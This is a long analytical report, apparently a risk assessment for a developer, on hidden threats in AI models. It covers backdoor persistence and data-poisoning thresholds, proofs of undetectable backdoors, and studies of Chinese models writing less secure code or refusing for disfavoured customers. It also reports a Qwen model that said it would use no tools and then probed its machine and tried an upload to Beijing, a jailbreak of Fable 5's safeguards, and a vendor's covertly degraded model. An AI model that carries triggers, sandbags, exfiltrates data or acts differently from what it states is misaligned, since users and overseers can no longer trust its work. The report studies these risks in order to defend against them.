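An agent that meets the trigger often is still likely to misbehave at some point, even after the rate of misbehaviour falls from 100% to 7%. If it meets the trigger thirty times, with an independent 7% chance each time, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is almost 90%. A single leak of credentials may be all an attacker needs. The lower rate also makes the backdoor harder to find, because a tester who happened to try the right trigger once would probably see nothing.

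The experiment has a serious weakness as a model of real development, because its persistence figures come from weak agents and a simplified course of training. The clean 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard programming test, but only 6.7% after the researchers planted the ordinary backdoor and 4.7% after the simulated developer's training. No developer would release a coding agent whose training had gone that badly, and most would have rejected the base model at the start. The 7-billion-weight model improved with training, but only to 9%. Syros and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this loss of performance, so poor performance is not a reliable warning.

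Backdoors have proved more persistent in other experiments. In *BadAgent*, an earlier study that Matsuoka summarises, attacks on agents generally still succeeded more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. Together with the Llama results, this suggests that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on details such as how the attacker trained it and how the developer trains the model afterwards. The attacker can test many versions before release, while the developer usually gets one attempt and can't measure whether it removed the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

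### How many documents an attacker needs

In the experiments so far, the attacker could train the model directly. Someone who can only publish pages on the web has much less control. It used to seem that this attacker would need to supply a fixed share of the training data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

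The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1% of the data, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, and adding clean text barely weakened their effect.

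The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This makes poisoning by a third party more plausible than it was. A larger training set requires no more poisoned pages and offers more places to put them. But the result leaves open most of what a frontier developer would want to know:

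- **Survival.** The researchers did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The paper says plainly that it does not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.
- **Complexity.** Producing gibberish is about as simple as a behaviour can be. Writing subtly flawed code in one kind of project means recognising the project and knowing how to write the flaw. Nobody has shown that 250 web pages could teach a model to do that.
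- **Scale.** The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. The trend was flat across the sizes tested, which is a reason to expect it to continue but not a measurement.

AISLE's experiment produced a backdoor that depended on the project, but the attacker chose all of the fine-tuning data. Someone who publishes web pages doesn't control the billions of other documents in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could plant a backdoor this complex.

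### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The experiments show that some methods fail to remove certain backdoors, but better methods might succeed. A 2022 mathematical result sets a firmer limit on one possible defence, detecting the backdoor first.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, perhaps in the requested amount. The bank wants to know whether its model has such a backdoor.

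The paper gives "undetectable" an exact meaning. Call the honestly trained classifier *h* and the backdoored one *g*, and let each output +1 or −1. Whoever holds the key can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). Now take any test *T* that outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *T*, the difference

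|Pr[*T*(*g*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. The test then flags the backdoored model no more often than it flags an honest one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test that took longer than the age of the universe might still succeed.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the bank is allowed to see. In the black-box version, the bank can only submit inputs and look at the answers. An attacker can backdoor any classifier, and without the key it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. This version assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already relies on. Finding such an input without the key would be as hard as forging a signature.

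In the white-box version, the bank also gets the weights and the training data, and it still can't detect the backdoor. But the proof covers only certain simple models, including neural networks with a single hidden layer, trained by methods that rely heavily on random numbers. The attacker tampers only with those random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard on average or in the worst case, such as problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and finding a hidden cluster in a random network. These assumptions are unproven, although cryptographers consider them reasonable.

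The theorem's two versions correspond roughly to hosted and open-weight models. The black-box version, which applies to customers of a hosted model, is very general. The version for developers who download a model's weights doesn't cover anything like a modern language model. Both versions concern classifiers rather than systems that write text or run commands, so they apply most directly to a grader or reviewer that gives a yes-or-no verdict.

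The paper also considers whether a user could skip detection and remove a backdoor by training the model a little more. It shows that black-box backdoors can be made to survive such training, but leaves the question open for white-box backdoors.

A newer theorem, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits what an attacker can do by poisoning data alone. It assumes the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which teach the model which inputs should set off the backdoor. If training can learn the attacker's rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and just as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training. So this attacker can't install a working backdoor that is impossible to reconstruct. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory.

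Defenders have trouble getting the examples, because a developer that suspects a backdoor has usually never seen it triggered, and having the weights doesn't provide any inputs that trigger it. Also, Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor, which is a different task from detecting one.

Under the theorem, a stranger who poisons web pages cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection through labels alone. The theorem doesn't apply to a malicious model maker, who can set the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues wrote a protected backdoor into a model's weights this way. None of this shows how well practical tests work against ordinary backdoors, which lack such protection.

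### From planted backdoors to real models

Researchers deliberately planted every backdoor described here. Their experiments show that a model can carry hidden behaviour through later training, but they can't show how many released models do. Hubinger compared his own work to infecting laboratory mice with a disease, which doesn't reveal how many people have it. He said the paper examines what would happen if such a model existed, not how likely one is.

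There is little direct evidence of real cases. Mada cites PoisonGPT as an example of this kind of attack happening in the wild, but PoisonGPT was a demonstration. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 for a larger scenario, in which a trigger sets off dormant behaviour in many AI agents at once and causes widespread damage. He found published examples of the separate steps but no public record of the whole sequence.

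The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because even an active one can look like an ordinary bug. How common they are is unknown, so it would be wrong to assume either that they never occur or that they probably do.

Altering an open-weight model took few resources in these experiments, so the main obstacles to planting hidden harmful behaviour in one are having a reason to do it and getting other people to use the result.

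A backdoor also needs the means to do harm. Matsuoka notes that a model running on an isolated machine can't send stolen data anywhere, whatever its weights contain. Isolation protects a frontier developer less than most users, because a model that writes training code or grades answers can do damage without a network connection.

The studies are weaker evidence about misalignment that arises by accident than about deliberate backdoors. Hubinger's team meant their scratchpad models to represent an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims, but they supplied the deceptive reasoning themselves. Such reasoning might be harder or easier to remove if a model developed it on its own, and Hubinger thought it hard to predict which. The experiments match the threat of deliberate backdoors much more closely, because a real attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose. To learn how often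 anyone has planted a backdoor, researchers have to examine models that companies have released.

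## Do released models write less secure code for some users?

Three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a customer or cause that Beijing opposes. A developer like Northfield could easily miss this, because its usual tests probably wouldn't name any such customer. The evidence suggests that some models may behave this way, but the measured effects are fairly small or poorly documented, and nobody has shown that they are deliberate.

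CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, and Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) reports tests of four Chinese models and one American one. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes the company Hirundo's tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In all three cases, the testers kept the programming task the same and changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request.

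| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Luria, for Hirundo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | An industrial control system in Tibet, against no named customer | A US federal agency, against no named customer | A US defence contractor, against a Chinese one |
| Sample | 250 answers per system prompt | 1,016 scored runs in the whole study | 190 apps per contractor |
| Measure of insecurity | An AI judge's score | A combined score from several methods | Real attacks on running apps |
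| Main result | 27.2% vulnerable, against 19% | Qwen3-Coder's score rose 130% | 70% hackable, against 59% |
| American model given the same prompts? | Western models were, but those results are unpublished | Yes, and its score improved | No |

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the model's downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 system prompts and sent each combination five times. In one prompt, CrowdStrike told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

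The rise from 19% to 27.2% is a 43% increase, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The company also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Its earlier results, as summarised in the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), showed nearly twice as many flaws for some groups.

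Chance could explain part of this. If the answers are treated as independent, a gap of eight points would appear by chance in about 3 of every 100 comparisons of this size. CrowdStrike could make 120 comparisons with its baseline, so a few gaps this large should appear even if the customer made no difference. The Tibet result was apparently among the largest. CrowdStrike did not publish all 121 rates or say whether it had corrected for the number of comparisons. The bad results fell on politically sensitive groups, which suggests they were not due to chance. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because six of the eight places and groups on CrowdStrike's list are sensitive in China.

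The AI judge is another possible source of error. Code written for a Uyghur organisation may well contain the organisation's name, and the judge could score it differently for that reason alone. CrowdStrike doesn't say in its description of the method whether it hid such details from the judge.

It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to DeepSeek. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, points out that CrowdStrike did not publish how the Western models responded to the sensitive prompts. It gave only their baseline rates.

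The finding on refusals is firmer because counting them takes less judgement. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal as its final answer. So political restrictions affect how this model handles programming tasks, whether or not they make its code less secure.

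### An unsuccessful replication

Two researchers in the MATS training programme could not reproduce the code-security result, as gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They gave the model 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's sensitive phrases and a neutral control. They saw no noticeable difference, either with a judge that scored from 1 to 5 or with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They then ran 282 samples from a security benchmark that scans code for known flaws without an AI judge, and again saw no difference.

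This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, a real gap of eight points would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. The researchers' judge also rated about 85% of the control answers vulnerable, which left little room for the sensitive phrases to raise that rate. The researchers warned that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many experimental details.

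CrowdStrike's baseline for the same model was 19%. The difference between 19% and 85% must come mostly from the choice of tasks and the definition of "vulnerable", so percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, tested five models in May 2026 and published the results in June. For its main comparison, it added one phrase to the system prompt, saying that the code was for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%, two other Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, and Kimi K2.5's didn't change. The score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%.

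Claude, the American model, serves as a control. A model might reasonably write more secure code for government software, as Claude apparently did, but Qwen3-Coder's score moved sharply in the opposite direction.

The 130% is hard to interpret. Booz Allen says that it scored each sample by several methods, but it doesn't give the formula that combines them. A higher score could mean more flaws, more serious flaws, or both. The score isn't a share of programs, so the 130% does not mean that 130% more programs were vulnerable.

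The sample is also small. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016, and it attributes the gap to refusals. Five models, eight tasks and 27 system prompts make 1,080 combinations, so there was less than one scored run per combination on average. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times but doesn't say how many runs the 130% figure is based on. Refusals could also distort the comparison if a model refuses the harder tasks for one customer but not for another, because the scored programs would then come from different mixes of tasks.

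Booz Allen used another good control for refusals, pairing requests that were identical except that one concerned China and the other Russia. It reports in an appendix that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russia version. But its chart of refusal rates for China-related tasks shows no model above 80%. The models may well refuse selectively, but the report overstates how consistently they do so.

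The firm concedes it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it still recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. It also advertises that it can test foreign models, so it stands to gain if customers are worried.

### Hirundo's attacks on working apps

Hirundo measured insecurity more directly. It asked Qwen3-Coder many times to build the same small web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret. It then ran ready-made attacks from BaxBench, a public security benchmark, against each working app, and counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded. This method doesn't rely on an AI judge's opinion, but it can only find flaws that one of the attacks exploits.

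Luria reports that apps for a US defence contractor were "19% more likely" to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. That figure is relative to the Chinese contractor's rate. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the rates as 59% for the Chinese contractor and 70% for the American one, a difference of 11 apps in every 100.

Most of the apps written for each customer were therefore hackable. Anyone who used this fairly small model for such a task would have to check and repair the code, whoever it was for.

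If the rates cover all 190 apps for each contractor, a gap this large would arise by luck about one time in 40. That would be decent evidence from a single comparison planned in advance. But Hirundo tested several customers, looked for two kinds of flaw, and ran some prompts with an added instruction to write secure code. Its three headline results come from different combinations of these:

- Apps for the US contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese contractor.
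- Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets.
- With the security instruction, apps for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for a neutral customer. Here the US contractor had only 70 apps.

The more combinations a company can choose from, the less surprising it is that some show a gap. The first result alone also can't show whether the American contractor got worse code than usual or the Chinese contractor got better code than usual.

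Hirundo also altered the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. Luria takes this as proof that the political alignment caused them. The result suggests this, but gaps partly due to luck would also tend to shrink in any second round of tests. A better control would use the same technique to remove an unrelated trait and check that the gaps remained. Hirundo promotes this kind of alteration as a product, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

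By November 1, the news site anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's work and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). The CrowdStrike and Booz Allen reports don't include replies from the makers of the Chinese models either.

### Tests of American and European models

Studies of other models show that differences between countries can easily appear by chance. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.7 million programs from seven models made by American and European companies. The researchers told each model to take on an identity, such as a nationality or an occupation, and then gave it ordinary programming problems.

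At first, nationality seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons. The researchers then shuffled the nationality labels among answers to the same problem to see how much variation chance alone would produce. The typical variation between nationalities was no greater than in the shuffled data. The study did not measure security, so it doesn't refute the reports about Chinese models, but none of those reports describes this kind of check, which they also need.

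*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly by describing the user instead of assigning the model an identity. Across more than 35,000 programs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct answers 1.5 percentage points less often on average when the prompt described the user, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave them more often. Security flaws followed no systematic pattern. However, the tasks were programming-contest problems, which rarely involve passwords or databases and so offer few chances for serious security mistakes.

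Irrelevant personal details can thus change the quality of an American model's code too, presumably without anyone having intended it.

### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has evaluated several Chinese models. Its published findings cover the models' capabilities and resistance to attack, but include no test of whether the security of their code depends on the customer.

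In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. That model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

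These gaps are far larger than the ones in the code studies, and the American models were given the same tests. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page is a serious problem for Northfield whoever the customer is, even if no one has tampered with its weights. Not all Chinese models have this weakness, though. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly available attacks of this kind never succeeded against that model, although it was less resistant than closed American models to attacks tailored to each model.

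CAISI isn't a neutral party, though it has no product to sell. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

### Possible explanations

There are four main explanations for the gaps in code security, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
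| **Deliberate design:** the maker trained the model to write weaker code for certain customers | Training examples that pair those customers with flawed code, or one unusual flaw that appears for them and nobody else |
| **Side effect of political training:** teaching the model to avoid or condemn a topic also made its other work on that topic worse | A gap that appears only after the political training, and that closes when researchers suppress the political trait but not when they suppress other traits |
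| **Associations in the training text:** the model imitates the kind of code or language that usually appears near a customer's name | A gap that already exists after pretraining, and that also appears in other countries' models trained on similar text |
| **Chance:** the researchers made many comparisons and reported the largest gaps | A gap that disappears in a larger test by someone else, with the comparison chosen in advance |

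CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that, as a side effect of training, the model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and so to respond badly in general when they appear. Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, where training models on insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated conversations.

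In one example from Booz Allen, MiniMax M2.5 was asked to write air-defence software. It cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the code anyway. The code had more bugs than usual and tried to load six software packages that didn't exist. A partly triggered refusal could plausibly make code worse in this way, but one example can't establish that it does. This explanation also makes more sense for Tibet than for a US bank or federal agency, neither of which is an obvious target of Chinese censorship.

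Researchers could test whether the security gap is a side effect by examining the models' internal features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified one feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that correspond to alignment with the Chinese government, and used 30 questions on topics such as Tiananmen Square to measure how each affects answers. Turning such a feature down while the model writes code would show whether the security gap depends on it. This test would not rule out deliberate design, because a developer could have used the same feature to create the gap.

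The small size of the gaps also makes sabotage look less likely. AISLE's planted backdoor added its line in every Linux kernel task and in none of the others, whereas Qwen3-Coder usually wrote hackable apps for both the American and the Chinese contractor. The Chinese government would gain little from common flaws that any attacker could exploit and that also appear in a Chinese defence contractor's software. A careful saboteur might still prefer a small increase in ordinary mistakes because it is easy to deny, so this argument isn't conclusive. On the published evidence, chance or a side effect of training seems more likely than sabotage.

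Some precautions make sense for a developer under any of these explanations. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding agent in the environment where they will use it, since general benchmarks won't include their names and projects. Northfield could also leave its name and customers out of the system prompt, though an agent that reads the company's files would probably find them there.

### The search for a planted backdoor

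As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a deliberately planted backdoor in a major released model. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than either company did. Booz Allen reported that the code the models wrote contained no backdoors. The models themselves could still contain backdoors, but the firm had no proof of intent there either.

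In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an incident from a security test in which it had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to a storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

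Cohere's Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting" (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). But Cohere, which makes competing models, said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought it was more likely left over from training. The server belonged to Alibaba's cloud service, which a model trained by Alibaba might well have learned to use, and the string involved contained nothing worth stealing. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

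Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. A developer whose agents made ten million calls could still see dozens of attempts, and the uploads could succeed on a machine with ordinary internet access.

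## What can a vendor change, hide or withdraw in a hosted model?

A company that uses a hosted model depends on the vendor every time it sends a request. The vendor can add instructions to the request, choose which model answers it, alter that model, or close the company's account.

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its newest model would secretly give less help to some AI developers, then withdrew the model for nineteen days because of a government order. At the end of the month, a user found that Anthropic's coding program had been secretly marking users who had links to China. These cases all involve Anthropic, which disclosed the first one itself, so they don't show that other vendors behave better.

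### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with restrictions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* screened requests for these subjects. When one found a match, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

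The model's system card, a 319-page document about its tests and safeguards, described a further restriction on "frontier LLM development". This meant work such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage, which states that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective, using methods such as these:

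- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction.
- *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of weights, often extra ones that a vendor can switch on for some requests and off for others.

A customer who asked for Fable 5 by name would still have received an answer from Fable 5, so using a fixed version name would not have protected them.

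The card described reduced help and did not mention planted errors. In another passage, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from the reduced effectiveness and that Claude would "still respond helpfully". It did not say how much less effective the model would be.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated worry was that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers would ignore the ban, so Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier.

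Anthropic explained its use of a hidden safeguard only after people complained. According to its statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for ways around it, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic also said that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It had chosen secrecy partly so that it could release the model sooner.

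The case for some restriction is reasonable. If a model can help people build more dangerous models, selling it to everyone carries a risk, and a company doesn't normally have to help its competitors. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls Anthropic's reasons for the restriction "fully legitimate", even if they were partly commercial, and criticises only the secrecy.

### The objections and the reversal

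Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, argued that a company that wants to slow frontier progress should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic's policy did the opposite, he argued, so the leading company would keep advancing and its lead would grow.

Howard's proposal would slow the leader, but his claim that the frontier would then stop advancing doesn't follow, because a rival could use the leader's model to build a better one, as Anthropic feared. The disagreement is mostly about whether it is more dangerous for one company to pull ahead or for less careful companies to catch up.

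Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports other reactions to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, worried that the policy would hold back people who build AI for medical research.

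The secrecy drew a wider range of critics. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". Anthropic intended the behaviour, but a user would have had the same experience as with a model that had learned to sandbag because its training went wrong. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for the other subjects.

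On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would visibly route requests flagged as frontier development to Opus 4.8. It also apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on June 11, describes the new arrangement. When the request comes from one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers and the app tells the user. When it comes from a developer's own software, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns a reason, but the developer can choose to have another model answer automatically.

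The silent version of the safeguard was in use for three days at most, because Fable 5 went offline on June 12. None of these critics identified a project that it had damaged, but such damage is hard to identify when a safeguard is silent.

### How much of a developer's work the safeguard could affect

Anthropic had estimated that the silent safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". Those organisations could have been heavily affected even though the share of total traffic was small.

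Suppose 100,000 organisations send 100 requests each, or 10 million in total. The safeguard affects 0.03% of these, or 3,000 requests. If the affected requests all come from 0.1% of the organisations, those 100 organisations send 10,000 requests between them, and the safeguard affects 30% of those. If the affected requests came from fewer organisations, the share would be higher.

If each of these organisations sends *k* times as many requests as the average organisation, the safeguard affects at least 30%/*k* of their traffic.

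| Use per affected organisation | Minimum share of its traffic affected, on average |
|---|---|
| Same as the overall average | 30% |
| 10 times the average | 3% |
| 100 times the average | 0.3% |

Large AI developers probably use far more than the average customer, so the lower rows are more realistic for them. But the share of requests affected can be much higher for a single team than for the whole company. If the safeguard affected 3% of Northfield's requests, and all of those came from a training team that sent 10% of the company's requests, it would affect 30% of that team's requests.

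These figures assume that all the affected traffic came from the small group. If "concentrated" means only that most of it did, the figures would be somewhat lower. Anthropic's numbers were also a forecast published at release.

### Why silence matters for research

Suppose Northfield's engineers have an idea for making training faster. They ask their hosted agent to implement it, and the new version is slower than the old one. Either the idea is bad or the agent implemented it badly.

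Coding agents make mistakes even without safeguards, so researchers always face some of this uncertainty. They can usually reduce it by checking the agent's record on similar tasks or asking it to try again. Neither works well against a silent safeguard, because the agent's good record may come from tasks the safeguard didn't affect, and a second attempt would probably trigger it again.

The safeguard could also bias a comparison between two ideas. If the description of only one idea triggers the classifier, the agent will do better work on the other. Northfield might then choose the worse idea and have no reason to doubt the result.

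Users can't report false alarms they never see. Anthropic expected very few, but customers couldn't verify this. Safety researchers would be especially likely to trigger them because, like frontier developers, they train and fine-tune models and write similar code.

If the fallback is visible, Northfield knows which requests were blocked, so it can count them, give those tasks to another model, and leave doubtful results out of its comparisons. It still doesn't get the strongest model's help with those tasks.

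Northfield also has to trust the vendor to report every restriction. Another vendor could use the same methods without mentioning them in a system card. Northfield could compare new answers with old ones to check whether the model had changed, but it could easily miss a safeguard that affects only a narrow set of tasks. Vendors also make changes that aren't aimed at anyone. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026, developers complained that quiet updates to Claude Code had made it worse.

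### Hidden markers in Claude Code

On June 30, 2026, a Reddit user reported finding hidden code in Claude Code, a program developers install on their own computers. According to The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026), the code had been there since a version released on April 2. The code checked the computer's time zone and its proxy settings, which can route internet traffic through another machine, against two hidden lists. One list reportedly named Chinese company networks, cloud regions and AI labs, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

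When the program found a match, it made tiny changes to the date format and punctuation of the system prompt. A user would be unlikely to notice these changes, but Anthropic could see from them that the request probably came from someone with links to China.

Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar described the markers as an experiment and promised to remove them in the next release. He reportedly said they were meant to stop people from reselling accounts and distilling Claude. This motive is plausible. Anthropic doesn't allow people to use its services in China, and in a letter dated June 10 it had accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks.

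A time zone or proxy setting doesn't show what a person is doing, so the same check would flag an ordinary programmer in Shanghai. As of early July, no independent security firm had published a full audit of the code, so the details come mainly from the Reddit user's analysis. The engineer did confirm that the markers existed.

Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code at work from July 10, according to a single source who spoke to Reuters. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) describes an internal order to remove all Claude software from employees' computers. It adds that not all other Chinese technology companies followed, despite a widely read prediction that they would. A reader commented on the article that, according to Alibaba employees, the company had earlier offered Claude through an internal cloud platform, but employees found it more convenient to run Claude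 Code on their own computers.

On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code and advised users to uninstall it or upgrade to a version without the hidden code. An upgrade could solve the problem because the code was in the *client*, the program on the user's computer. A skilled person can take such a program apart and see what it does, as the Reddit user did. Nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights this way, and installing a new client would not remove it.

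The effects also differed. The markers identified certain users, but none of these accounts suggests that Claude wrote worse code for them. A vendor could combine such markers with a silent safeguard to give chosen customers worse service, but there is no evidence that Anthropic did so. A vendor wouldn't need hidden markers to target an openly paying customer such as Northfield, because the account already identifies the company.

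### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of partners. Anthropic had to block foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American customers.

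The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, because they could use other models instead. But Anthropic had an interest in showing that its product was safe.

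The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A developer that had built its work around Fable 5 lost the model for nineteen days and got back a service that behaved differently.

Northfield could have prepared for the suspension by arranging to use a second vendor and switching when the model became unavailable. A second vendor is less useful against silent degradation, because Northfield wouldn't know when to switch.

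### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, feared that Anthropic might interfere with models the military was already using. In a dispute over contract terms, the department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

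In March the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to risks such as spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which disagreed.

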